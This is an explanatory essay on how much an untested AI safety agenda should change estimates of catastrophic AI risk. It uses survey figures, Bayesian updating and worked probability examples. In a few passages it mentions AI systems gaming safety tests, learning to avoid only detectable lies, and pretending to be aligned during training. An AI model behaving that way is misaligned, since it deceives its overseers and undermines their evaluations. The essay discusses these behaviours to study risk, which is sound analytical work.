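# How much should an unproven research agenda move estimates of catastrophic AI risk?

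## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

AI safety research is the study of how to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing great harm, up to and including killing everyone. Researchers tend to organise their work into research agendas, which are plans for finding a way to make advanced AI safe. An agenda is unproven if argument, theory or small trials support it but nobody has shown that it works on the kind of system it is meant for.

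Respected researchers sometimes announce that an unproven agenda has made them far more hopeful. Yoshua Bengio, one of the architects of modern deep learning, did so in January 2026, as Goldman (2026) reported in *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*. Anyone who hears such news and already has an opinion about AI risk must decide how far to change it. They could copy the researcher's whole change of mind, wait for results before changing their own, or move by some amount in between, which is hard to determine. Waiting assumes that the news carries no information, even though it feels cautious. They might move because the idea itself looks good, or because the researcher probably knows more than they do. Deference means moving one's own probability towards someone else's because of who they are or what they know.

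When people talk about hope, they also tend to conflate three claims: that a solution may exist, that it will be ready and in use in time, and that humanity will avoid catastrophe. Someone can be nearly sure that a solution exists but expect it to arrive too late, or expect it to arrive in time but still fear a disaster it would not prevent.

### Risk credences

A risk credence is the probability that a person gives to an AI-caused catastrophe. It is popularly called P(doom), a term Harford describes as suddenly mainstream in *The problem with P(doom)* (2026). A credence means little without a specified outcome and time period, and many credences are also conditional on an assumption, such as fast AI progress.

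In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads work at the AI company Anthropic on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), wrote on X that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. His estimate specified both an outcome and a period, but others dropped or changed the period when they repeated it. The CBS News headline, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026), left out the decade. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) quoted Hubinger correctly but a few lines later restated the claim as a greater than 10% chance by 2030. If the danger were the same every year, a 10% chance over ten years would mean a little over 4% by the end of 2030, so the restated claim is more than twice as strong as the original.

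Surveys help because they fix the wording in advance. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, by the Forecasting Research Institute, reports answers collected in May and June 2026 from AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are generalist forecasters with a strong measured record on short-term questions. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method. The experts answered anonymously over three rounds, read one another's reasons and could revise their answers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an older and larger survey of 2,778 published AI researchers, conducted in October 2023. *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*, by 80,000 Hours, gives figures from an earlier forecasting tournament.

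| Who answered | Outcome | Period | Condition | Credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, median (Forecasting Research Institute) | An AI-driven event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | By 2050 | None | 62% |
| The same experts | AI catastrophe in which over 10% of people die within five years | By 2050 | Slow AI progress | 1% |
| The same experts | As above | By 2050 | Rapid AI progress | 5% |
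| The same experts | As above | By 2100 | Rapid AI progress | 10% |
| Experts, mean (Saeri and colleagues) | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm, from dangerous AI capabilities | 2025–2030 | No new measures against AI risks | 21.5% |
| AI researchers, median (Grace and colleagues) | Human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None given | None | 5% |
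| AI experts (80,000 Hours) | Human extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | None | 3% |
| Superforecasters (80,000 Hours) | Human extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | None | 0.38% |

Estimates of catastrophic AI risk depend heavily on which outcome is being forecast. The same panel that gave 62% to a serious AI-driven event by 2050 gave between 1% and 5% to the death of a tenth of humanity by that year, depending on how fast AI advances. A newspaper could truthfully report either figure as what experts think about AI catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues point to the same effect when they compare their results with forecasting tournaments, whose participants gave a catastrophe a 0.01% to 0.35% chance by 2030. In one of those tournaments, a catastrophe had to kill 800 million people. In the Delphi study, one million deaths was enough, and so was a cyberattack that cost $100 billion and killed nobody.

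The period an estimate covers matters too, though its effect is harder to isolate. According to 80,000 Hours, even forecasters sceptical of AI risk saw a 30% chance of catastrophic AI outcomes over the next thousand years. The superforecasters' estimate for extinction by 2100 was 0.38%. The longer period explains only part of this gap, because "catastrophic outcomes" is a wider category than extinction.

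Estimates also depend on the conditions they assume. In the Forecasting Research Institute's slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers, while in its rapid scenario AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The experts' figure is five times as high in the rapid scenario as in the slow one for both 2050 and 2100, and more than twelve times as high for 2030 (1% compared with 0.08%). People repeating an estimate can drop its conditions as easily as its dates. In a much-repeated result from the 2023 survey, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction. That question assumed that people had built AI able to outperform humans on all tasks, as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) correctly records.

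Estimates of extinction risk can depend heavily on who is asked, even when the wording barely changes. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard University gave a median answer of around 50% to a lightly altered version of the 2023 survey's extinction question, ten times the AI researchers' median of 5%. The audience was self-selected, and AI had also advanced a good deal in the two years between the surveys. Small changes of wording made little difference among AI researchers, with AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the 2023 survey reporting medians of 5% or 10% across the versions of the question. Individual experts' estimates vary much more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists figures from 46% for the alignment researcher Paul Christiano to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, and warns that many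 experts name no period and that "doom" can mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or something looser.

### Which catastrophe

An agenda that would prevent one kind of catastrophe may do nothing about another. In a loss of control, AI systems act against human wishes and people cannot stop them. Christiano spoke in September 2026 of a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", as quoted in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026). In misuse, the AI does what its user wants, but the user wants something terrible, such as a new pathogen. Concentration of power also doesn't require the AI to disobey. It happens when a company, a government or a small group gains so much power from AI that nobody else can check it.

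Experts see serious dangers besides loss of control, and it isn't clear that they consider loss of control the largest. Saeri and colleagues' panel gave mean probabilities of catastrophic harm by 2030 of 21% from AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks, 18% from centralised power and unfairly shared benefits, and about 17% from misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals that conflict with human ones. These estimates assume no new measures against AI risks. With what the survey called pragmatic mitigations, they fell to 12%, 11% and 9%. The figures can't be added together to give an overall risk because the categories overlap, and the panel never estimated the chance that at least one of the catastrophes happens. The power category includes ordinary economic inequality as well as seizures of control.

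Bengio's own earlier writing has a neat way of keeping the causes apart. In 2023 Bengio, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, asked readers to put probabilities on four statements, all of which assume no relevant change in regulation:

- A: within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI at a cost that a midsize company can afford.
- B: given A, someone will deliberately instruct such an AI to do something catastrophic.
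- C: given A, someone will instruct it in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
- D: given A, and B or C, existing defences will protect humanity.

Catastrophe requires A, at least one of B and C, and the failure of D. Bengio therefore approximates the risk as

P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D)).

Suppose, for illustration, that A and D are each 50% and B and C are each 40%. The bracket then comes to 64%, and the whole product to 16%. If a safety agenda succeeds completely and everyone uses it, C drops to zero and the risk falls to 10%. Eliminating misalignment removes only six of the sixteen percentage points because the risk of deliberate misuse remains. The formula also treats B and C as independent. If the same reckless conditions tend to produce both, eliminating misalignment reduces the risk by less than six points.

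However, Bengio argues in the same text that safe AI systems could help defend people against rogue or misused ones, in which case the agenda would raise D as well. If D went from 50% to 70%, the risk in this example would fall to 6%. Concentration of power fits the scheme less well. It could come under B if someone orders an obedient AI to help them seize control, and a technique that makes AI reliably obedient might then help that person. One of Saeri and colleagues' experts considered power centralisation hard to reverse "through technical interventions alone".

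### From idea to adoption

"Unproven" covers a lot of ground. An agenda can pass through five stages, and at each of them something different remains open.

A research agenda starts as an idea, usually an argument that AI systems of a certain design would be safe. At this stage the argument itself is unproven. It may have a flaw that nobody has noticed, or it may rely on words such as "honest" or "harmless" that nobody has yet defined precisely enough to test.

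Some ideas then become theorems. A mathematician proves that any system satisfying certain assumptions has some desirable property. Even if a computer has checked every line of the proof, the agenda can still fail, because real systems may not satisfy the assumptions. For example, the theorem might assume that training finds the best possible solution, when real training finds only a decent one, or that a system has more computing power than anyone will ever own.

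In a small trial, researchers build a working version of a method and measure what it does. This does not show that the result will hold for larger models. A large model may have abilities that a small one lacks, such as recognising a test and behaving well while it lasts. A method that costs little to run on a small model may also be too expensive to use on a large one.

In a full-scale trial, researchers apply the method to systems as capable as those it is meant for. If the trial clearly succeeds, the agenda is no longer unproven in the sense defined above. Some doubt remains because no one can stage a real catastrophe to see whether the method would prevent it.

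The remaining step is adoption, where the uncertainty is about what people will do. Developers have to put the method into their products, including the developers who care least about safety. Saeri and colleagues describe the obstacle as a collective-action problem, in which a company that slows down to invest in safety bears the competitive disadvantage itself while the benefits go to society at large.

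The stages do not always come in this order. Many machine learning methods work well with no theorem behind them, and companies sometimes adopt a technique before anybody has tested it thoroughly. But the list helps to separate claims that people combine when they talk about hope. Work up to the full-scale trial bears on whether a solution exists. Whether it is ready in time depends on how long all the stages take together and on the period the risk credence covers. An agenda that needs fifteen years can do little to change a credence about the next ten.

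### Updating a probability

The rest is a small vocabulary for changing one's mind by a definite amount. A used car will do as an example.

Before seeing this car, a buyer who knows the model believes there is a 20% chance of a serious hidden fault. That is the prior, the probability before new evidence. It can also be written as odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false. Here the odds are 20 to 80, or 1 to 4.

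The buyer starts the engine and hears a knock. Suppose 60% of cars with a serious fault knock, and 10% of sound ones do. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false, so here it is 60 divided by 10, or 6. Using Bayes' rule, the standard rule for learning from evidence, the buyer multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio. Odds of 1 to 4 become 6 to 4, a probability of 60%. This is the posterior, the probability after the evidence, and it becomes the prior for whatever the buyer learns next.

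A knock raises the buyer's estimate a lot only because sound cars seldom knock. If half of them did, the ratio would be 1.2 and the probability would rise from 20% to about 23%. Similarly, how much a researcher's hopeful announcement should change an estimate depends on how much more often researchers make such announcements about agendas that will work than about those that won't.

Before starting the engine, the buyer could also have worked out how much the test was likely to matter, since a knock would raise the probability to 60% and a quiet engine would lower it to 10%. The value of information is how much a person expects the answer to a question to change their probability for another event. It is considerable for the engine test and about zero for the colour of the floor mats.

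The buyer still doesn't know where the 20% came from. A prior often starts from a base rate, the share of similar past cases that ended in a given way. If a builder promises a new kitchen in six weeks and finished three of the last ten on time, the base rate for finishing on time is 30%. The set of past cases behind a base rate is the reference class, and somebody has to choose it. Using every kitchen in the city instead of the builder's last ten may well give a different base rate.

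The choice can matter even where the records are good. *How likely are various precursors of existential risk* counts four major pandemics in the past hundred years and calculates from them a 33.5% chance of at least one in the next ten. The Spanish flu of 1918 to 1920 fell just outside the window. Lengthening the window by a few years to include it raises the figure to a little under 40%. Forecasters also have to choose what to count. The same century had twelve years in which a pandemic killed more than about one person in 8,500, but only four years in which a period of such deaths began.

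Choosing a comparison is much harder for an untested AI safety agenda. Drugs entering human trials, plans for fusion power and earlier alignment agendas all resemble it in some respects, but none is an obvious match.

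## What probability theory says a proposal can do to a risk estimate

A new safety agenda can lower an estimate of AI risk in two ways. It may prevent a catastrophe, or its existence may be evidence that the problem is easier than people feared. These effects need separate calculations, because an agenda that fails could still have been evidence that someone else would succeed. The inputs below are illustrative.

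### Preventing a catastrophe

Suppose someone has a 30% risk credence for an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050. Loss of control accounts for 20 percentage points of this, and misuse and other causes for the remaining 10. A new agenda promises to keep advanced AI under control. This person gives it a 10% chance of working on the most capable systems. If it works, there is a 40% chance that it will be ready in time, and if it is ready in time, a 50% chance that developers will adopt it. Even then it would remove only 80% of the loss-of-control risk, or 16 points. The expected reduction is

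10% × 40% × 50% × 16 points = 0.32 points.

The estimate falls from 30% to about 29.7%. Nobody can estimate AI risk that precisely. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2022) estimated a risk of about 5% for an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. When he tried low and high values for his inputs, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood. A change of a third of a point is much smaller than that uncertainty. But a 1-in-300 chance of averting a global catastrophe is worth a lot of research funding, so an agenda can easily deserve money even if it barely changes the risk estimate.

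Even a reduction of 0.32 points may be too large, because the original 30% estimate presumably already included some chance that safety research would help. Suppose it included a 1.5% chance that some agenda of this kind would work, arrive in time and be adopted. If news of the proposal raises that chance to 2%, the increase is only half a percentage point, and the risk falls by 0.5% × 16 = 0.08 points.

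Published estimates do contain allowances like this. Carlsmith put a 40% probability on safe systems being much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive to deploy, and in explaining the figure he noted that fifty years is a long time to make progress. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog went further in an estimate that Max Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), discusses at length. It multiplies the chances that humanity misses each of five ways out of a catastrophe from misaligned AI:

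| Way out | Chance of it, if the earlier ones fail |
|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% |
| Ordinary training makes them safe enough | 70% |
| Researchers invent better alignment methods and developers use them | 70% |
| The AI misbehaves visibly and people shut it down | 60% |
| The AI turns out to be unable to defeat humanity | 20% |

The remaining probability is 90% × 30% × 30% × 40% × 80%, or 2.6%. Someone with this estimate already expects alignment researchers to come up with something good. If a new proposal is the kind of thing they were expecting, it doesn't change the estimate. If it is impressive enough to raise the 70% for better methods to 80%, the risk falls from 2.6% to 1.7%. Bentham's Bulldog also gave misuse an 8% probability, which an alignment method might not reduce.

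The chance of adoption matters as much as the chance that the science works, since doubling either one doubles the benefit. The chance of adoption may also be easier to change. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) uses a worked example from the AI Futures Project in which AI development at full speed carries a 75% probability of catastrophe. Under a safety-case regime, where outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it, the probability drops to about 40%. The 35-point difference shows that some forecasters expect binding rules to reduce risk much more than a new agenda that companies may ignore does in the example above. Both figures are judgements, so the difference isn't evidence that such a regime would work.

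### Showing that the problem is tractable

The problem of controlling advanced AI is tractable, as the term is used here, if researchers are likely to solve it in time. A second person thinks there is a 50% chance that the problem is tractable. They put the risk of catastrophe at 5% if it is and 35% if it isn't, so their overall estimate is 20%.

Then a promising proposal appears. This person thought that such a proposal had a 90% chance of appearing if the problem was tractable and a 70% chance if it wasn't, because clever people also have attractive ideas about problems they will never solve. The likelihood ratio is 90 divided by 70, or about 1.3. Even odds become 9 to 7, so the probability that the problem is tractable rises from 50% to 56%. The risk becomes

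56.25% × 5% + 43.75% × 35% = 18.1%.

The estimate falls by 1.9 points, which is nearly six times the direct benefit in the first example but still modest. The news is weak evidence because it was likely in either case. If someone had put the chances at 99% and 97%, their estimate would fall only to 19.8%.

A test can give this person much more information. Suppose a method has a 60% chance of passing a demanding trial if the problem is tractable and a 10% chance if it isn't. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 6. If the risk estimate again starts at 20%, a pass would cut it to 9.3% and a failure would raise it to 25.8%.

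| Event | Chance of the event | Chance that the problem is tractable afterwards | Risk afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A promising proposal appears | 80% | 56% | 18.1% |
| No promising proposal appears | 20% | 25% | 27.5% |
| A method passes the test | 35% | 86% | 9.3% |
| The method fails the test | 65% | 31% | 25.8% |

Learning whether a proposal appears shifts the estimate by an average of 3 points, up or down. Learning the test result shifts it by an average of 7.5 points, so by this measure the test has two and a half times the value of information.

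The 5% risk in the tractable case is low because somebody probably finds a solution and people use it, and this agenda might be that solution. Subtracting the agenda's direct benefit as well would therefore count some of the same successes twice.

Passing the test is also weaker evidence if AI systems can game it. Carlsmith's report gives the example of penalising a system for lying, which may teach it not to lie or may teach it only to avoid lies that people would catch. More capable systems are better at working out what their testers want to see, so an early problem can seem to go away as AI improves even though nobody has fixed it. Gaming therefore raises the chance of passing when the problem is intractable. If that chance is 40% instead of 10%, a pass lowers the risk only from 20% to 17%.

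People tend to misjudge the strength of evidence even when they are given all the probabilities. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, showed 500 people cards from one of two decks and asked how likely each deck was to be the source. Participants started at 50%. They moved too far when a card should have moved them to less than 60%, and not far enough when it should have moved them to two-thirds or more. They treated the weakest signals as about twice as strong as they were. The switch from overreaction to underreaction came at around 64%.

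People tend to overreact to evidence as weak as the proposal in the example, which should move someone from 50% to 56%, and underreact to evidence as strong as the passed test, which should move them to 86%. The curve that Augenblick and colleagues fitted to their data gives 58% for the proposal and 80% for the test, which makes the risk estimates 17.7% and 11.1% instead of 18.1% and 9.3%. So the overreaction to the proposal is slight when the probabilities are known. Outside the laboratory nobody knows them, and a person can easily mistake a ratio of 1.3 for a ratio of 6. The researchers also found that prices in sports betting and in options on the American stock market moved too much when the outcome was far off and too little when it was close. News about AI in 2050 is more like the distant bets.

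### Conservation of expected evidence

The possible results of the test average back to the starting point. There is a 35% chance of ending at 9.3% and a 65% chance of ending at 25.8%:

35% × 9.3% + 65% × 25.8% = 20%.

The same is true of the proposal, since 80% × 18.1% + 20% × 27.5% is also 20%. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, named this rule in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. Mathematicians know it as a case of the law of total expectation. Write H for a catastrophe and E for a passed test. Every catastrophe happens either after a pass or after a failure, so the probabilities of these two combinations add up to the probability of a catastrophe:

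P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and not E) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E).

The right-hand side is the average of the two possible later estimates, weighted by how likely each one is.

So if a promising proposal lowers someone's estimate of risk, the absence of one should raise it. Yudkowsky illustrates this with Friedrich Spee, a priest who in 1631 described how witch trials treated both an evil life and a good one as proof of guilt, because witches were said to pretend to be virtuous. Someone who grows more hopeful at every new alignment idea, but no less hopeful when years pass without one, makes the same mistake in favor of optimism. The two changes needn't be equally large. If a proposal was likely to appear anyway, its arrival should lower the estimate a little and its absence should raise it a lot, as in the table.

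A test can improve a decision even though nobody can expect it to lower the risk estimate on average. The philosopher Brian Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, sets out the standard explanation, a theorem in decision theory that an informed decision is never worse in expectation than an uninformed one. Suppose a government can pause AI development, which removes the risk but does as much harm as a 15% risk of catastrophe. At 20% risk, it should pause. If it can run the test first without adding any harm, it should go ahead after a pass, accepting a 9.3% risk, and pause after a failure. The chance of a pass is 35%, so the expected harm is equivalent to a risk of 35% × 9.3% + 65% × 15%, or about 13%. That is two points lower than if it paused without testing, although the average risk estimate is still 20%.

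The proposal alone has no value to this government, because the risk stays above 15% and pausing is the right decision whether or not one appears. People may still want such information. When Augenblick and colleagues let participants buy cards before guessing, most bought at least one card that was too uninformative to be worth its price. But when the cards were informative enough that buying three was the best choice, 81% bought fewer.

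### Predictable updating

Many people became more worried about AI when they tried GPT-4, although they could have predicted that AI would get better. In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), Carlsmith asks when such a change of mind is reasonable. He argues that a rational person can sometimes predict the direction of their next update, contrary to a common belief. Someone who is 99% sure that a candidate has won an election, and is about to open the newspaper, should be 99% sure of becoming more confident. They also have a 1% chance of dropping to zero, so their expected confidence stays at 99%.

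His example is GPT-6, which was still in the future at the time. Suppose someone thinks there is an 80% chance that it will be "scary smart", and would put the probability of doom at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. Their estimate today should then be 80% × 50% + 20% × 10% = 42%. If they say 10% because the danger doesn't feel real yet, they are ignoring the 80% chance they already give to GPT-6 being scary smart.

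Carlsmith thinks he made this mistake. His report gave a 65% chance that the relevant kind of AI would arrive by 2070 and a 5% chance of catastrophe. Together, these figures implied that once such AI existed, he would be about 92% confident that humanity would be fine. On reflection, he expected to be much more frightened than that, and he later raised his estimate of the chance of catastrophe to more than 10%.

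The same reasoning applies to good news. Suppose someone puts the risk at 30%, says a credible safety plan from a leading researcher would lower their estimate to 10%, and thinks there is an 80% chance of such a plan within the next few years. These numbers are inconsistent. Even if catastrophe were certain without a plan, the average would be 80% × 10% + 20% × 100% = 28%, which is below 30%. Either their current estimate is too high, or they expect to lower it too much when a plan arrives.

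Carlsmith notes that nobody should think there is more than a 1-in-x chance that their probability for something will grow x-fold. They should therefore put the chance of it doubling at no more than 50%, and the chance of a tenfold rise at no more than 10%. If a person at 5% had a 60% chance of later reaching 10%, their average future estimate would be at least 6%, when it should equal their current 5%.

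Good news has to raise the probability of avoiding catastrophe. Someone who is 90% sure of doom gives survival only a 10% chance, and should see at most a 20% chance of that ever reaching 50%. Carlsmith applies the same point to people who are 99.99% sure of doom, who should think it less than 1% likely that they will ever fall to 99% or below. A very pessimistic researcher should therefore be surprised to find hope. The limit hardly constrains people who are already fairly optimistic. Someone who puts the risk at 20% could consistently be almost 89% sure of falling to 10% later, provided the remaining 11% was a chance of learning that catastrophe was certain.

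Risk estimates can also rise temporarily even when the outcome will be good. Carlsmith borrows an example from the researcher Katja Grace about a boat on a river. There is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead and, if there is one, a 10% chance that it is big enough to kill the passengers, so their risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign one mile ahead will say so. The passengers will probably see no sign, and their estimate will then rise to 10%, even though they will probably survive. Similarly, someone who expects advanced AI to arrive, and probably to be safe, may grow more worried as it gets closer. Their overall risk estimate may then not fall, even if a new safety agenda slightly reassures them.

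However, Carlsmith warns against using this arithmetic to defend an old estimate that was bad. By the rule about doubling, he should have thought in 2021 that he was less than 50% likely to double his own figure. He doubled it soon afterwards, and isn't sure that new evidence justified the change. His advice is to "just say oops" and move to the better number. A researcher who reads a proposal and realises that they had been too gloomy should do the same, however large the change. But most of that change corrects the researcher's own mistake, and people who never made the mistake have no reason to copy the correction. One way to tell such corrections from responses to new evidence is to write down the expected updates beforehand, as a reader of Carlsmith's essay did in *Some of my predictable updates on AI*.

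### Several agendas at once

Researchers are pursuing many agendas, which together may matter even if a single one does not matter much. If five agendas each have the 2% chance of success from the first example, and their outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%. If a second success would add nothing, the expected fall in risk is 1.5 percentage points.

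But the five agendas are unlikely to be independent. They all face the same deadline, set by the pace of AI progress, and all need the same few developers to adopt them. Suppose either all five are ready in time or none are, with a 40% chance that they are, and either all five would be adopted or none would, with a 50% chance that they would. If each then has a 10% chance of working, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success is 40% × 50% × (1 − 0.9⁵), or 8.2%.

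All five agendas may also share a technical weakness, such as relying on AI systems to behave in new situations as they did in training. Suppose there is an 80% chance that this assumption is false, in which case none of the agendas works, and that each has a 50% chance of working if it is true. Each agenda still has the same 10% chance of working, but the chance that any of them succeeds in time falls to 20% × 20% × (1 − 0.5⁵), or 3.9%.

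| What the five agendas have in common | Chance that at least one succeeds | Expected fall in risk |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.6% | 1.5 points |
| The deadline and the developers | 8.2% | 1.3 points |
| These and a technical assumption | 3.9% | 0.6 points |
| Everything | 2.0% | 0.3 points |

The gap between independent and linked agendas widens as the list grows. Twenty independent agendas would have a 33% chance of producing at least one success, but with the shared deadline, developers and technical assumption, the chance could not exceed 4% however many agendas there were. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* warns in general terms that listing many alternative routes to an outcome can make it look too likely.

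*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) makes the same point about layers of protection. Ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time would all fail only once in ten billion cases if their failures were independent, but 10% of the time if they always failed in the same circumstances, which would make nine of them redundant.

Dung and Mai then compared seven alignment methods against seven general causes of failure. Their comparison, which they call exploratory, rests on argument rather than experiments. The three methods that are easiest to use today all train a model on feedback or supervision, and they share nearly all their weaknesses, including the risk that a model pretends to be aligned during training. Every method except Bengio's proposed "Scientist AI" was vulnerable to a system generalising dangerously from its alignment training. Scientist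 AI is a design for a system that explains and predicts without pursuing goals. Its one clear weakness in their comparison was that they expect it to be substantially less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, which would give companies a strong reason not to use it.

On this analysis, Scientist AI might work where the usual methods fail, so it adds more to the total chance of success than another variation on those methods would. But it is also less likely to be adopted, so giving it the same 50% chance of adoption as an inexpensive technique would overstate its effect on the risk estimate.

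Evidence from different agendas can also be correlated. If five teams reach promising proposals by unrelated paths, each with a likelihood ratio of 9 to 7, the ratios multiply to about 3.5 and the risk in the tractability example falls from 20% to 11.6%. If the proposals are versions of one idea, they count as roughly one piece of evidence, and the risk falls only to about 18.1%.

### Do long products understate success?

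Some people distrust multiplying the probabilities of several uncertain steps because the result is almost always small. Yudkowsky's *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* gives the example of a forecast the statistician Nate Silver made in August 2015. Silver listed six stages Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave each a 50% chance, and arrived at about 2%. By the time Trump had passed the first four, prediction markets put his chance of passing the last two at 74%, compared with the 25% implied by Silver's method.

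Yudkowsky identifies three errors behind such forecasts. People underestimate how much their view of the later stages would change if the earlier ones had gone well. They overlook other routes to the same result. They also prefer middling probabilities, so adding stages can make the overall probability as low as anyone likes.

All three could affect the calculation of 0.32 points. If an agenda works, it probably produced good early results, which would have attracted money and talent and made it ready sooner. Developers would also be more willing to adopt something with a clear record of success. Suppose that, given a method that works, the chance of its being ready in time is 60% instead of 40%, and the chance of adoption is 75% instead of 50%. The expected benefit more than doubles, to 0.72 points, but stays under one point because the method has only a 10% chance of working. Overlooked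 routes, such as a failed agenda that inspires a better one, would add to the benefit. The preference for middling numbers is a reason not to split the steps further, because three extra stages at 80% each would halve the benefit without adding any information.

The fallacy can also favour optimists. Carlsmith's 5% is the product of the probabilities of six steps that lead to catastrophe, so underestimating those probabilities makes the future look too safe. Nate Soares, also of MIRI, called the figure much too low in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. Another reviewer, in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, complained that the report focuses on how humanity might fail to avoid a catastrophe instead of how it might reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. Under the second framing, the difficult steps would be the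 ones towards safety. Anyone who divides catastrophe into many stages but treats an agenda's success as a single stage will get an optimistic estimate, and doing the reverse will give a pessimistic one.

Bentham's Bulldog knew about the fallacy and argued that his estimate avoided it, since each probability assumed that the earlier ways out had failed. Harms replied that saying so isn't enough to avoid it. Suppose someone splits the next hundred years into single years and gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligent AI in each, because that seems reasonable for a year they know nothing about. They will get a 63% chance of extinction over the century without having learned anything about AI.

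Multiplying probabilities is still a valid method. Carlsmith points out that some outcomes need many things to go right, and that a forecast with few steps can hide this. As a check, he redid his calculation with three steps instead of six and again got about 5%, though he admits that by then he was used to thinking in six steps. Yudkowsky had also criticised Jeff Kaufman's long calculation about cryonics (freezing people in the hope of later revival). Kaufman replied that his probabilities were conditional and that he saw only one likely route. He also wanted more examples of how the approach performs before anyone called it a fallacy.

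*Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) multiplies many factors to estimate a less than 1% chance that AI will transform the economy by 2043. In response to the charge that this approach has pessimism built in, the same framework was run to 2100 and gave about 41%. The safety agenda can be checked in the same way, by removing the deadline and assuming that the law requires adoption. The benefit then rises from 0.32 to 1.6 points. Most of the remaining doubt is about whether the method works, which a test could settle.

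### Removing a supposed impossibility

A proposal can have a much larger effect on someone who thought no solution existed. Dung and Mai cite a 2025 argument by Arvan that perfect alignment is provably impossible. Harms attributes the pessimism of researchers at MIRI to many years spent looking for solutions and "coming up empty-handed". A convincing counterexample should matter a great deal to anyone who is pessimistic for either reason.

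Suppose such a pessimist thinks there is a 10% chance that a workable solution exists. They put the risk at 95% if none exists and at 30% if one does, since it might still come too late or go unused. Their overall estimate is 88.5%. Proof that a workable solution exists would lower that estimate by 58.5 points, to 30%.

A promising proposal is weaker evidence than a proof. If this pessimist thinks such a proposal would appear 90% of the time in a world with a solution and 70% of the time in a world without one, the estimate falls only to 86.9%. If the second figure is 10%, because the proposal answers an objection that applied to all earlier ideas, the estimate falls to 62.5%. The size of the update depends on how often proposals that look this good appear when the problem has no solution. A theorem may rule out one argument for impossibility but barely change the estimate if its assumptions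 don't hold for real AI systems.

### Hope and precaution

The risk could also go up if companies and governments relax because a famous researcher has a plan. In the first example, the agenda had a 2% chance of success and an expected benefit of 0.32 percentage points. Complacency would cancel that benefit if it raised the loss-of-control risk from 20% to just over 20.3% in the other 98% of cases.

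Harms criticizes a related argument, "We might stop, therefore my P(doom) is low". Bentham's Bulldog had counted a possible global ban among the reasons for not expecting disaster. If people hear the low number and conclude that a ban is unnecessary, they remove one of the reasons it was low. A hopeful estimate that assumes continued effort on a safety agenda has the same problem.

On the other hand, a credible agenda can make caution more attractive. MIRI hopes for a global ban on advanced AI to give alignment research time to catch up, and a delay is easier to defend when researchers have something promising to finish. Nobody knows which effect would be stronger. Both are reasons to state what a risk estimate assumes about future precautions, though the reported credence should still be the one the evidence supports.

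### What would justify a large move

To lower the 30% estimate by 10 points through its direct benefit, the agenda would need a combined chance of success of 62.5%, or roughly 85% each for working, being ready in time and being adopted. The earlier estimate would also have to include almost no allowance for such a success. These numbers might be justified for a method that had passed a full-scale trial and that governments had already made compulsory, but hardly for an untested idea. Even certain success would leave a 14% risk, because the agenda does nothing about misuse and removes only four-fifths of the loss-of-control risk. The direct benefit is larger for people who think loss of control is most of the danger.

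As evidence about the problem, an agenda can justify a large change in the risk estimate if news of it would have been surprising if the problem were hard. The size of the change also depends on how much the person thinks tractability affects the risk. Each case in the table starts from a 20% risk and a 50% chance that the problem is tractable.

| Likelihood ratio of the news | Risk is 5% if tractable, 35% if not | Risk is 15% if tractable, 25% if not |
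|---|---|---|
| 1.3 (the promising proposal) | 18.1% | 19.4% |
| 6 (the passed test) | 9.3% | 16.4% |
| 20 (a much more decisive test) | 6.4% | 15.5% |

Someone in the right-hand column may think that competition or misuse will cause most of the trouble whether or not researchers solve alignment, so no technical result will change their estimate much. The effect of a result also depends on how sure a person already was that the problem was tractable. For someone who was 90% sure, and who puts the risk at 5% if the problem is tractable and 35% if it isn't, the passed test lowers the overall estimate from 8% to 5.5%. For someone who was 10% sure, the same result lowers it from 32% to 23%.

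## Experts who changed their outlook because of a research idea

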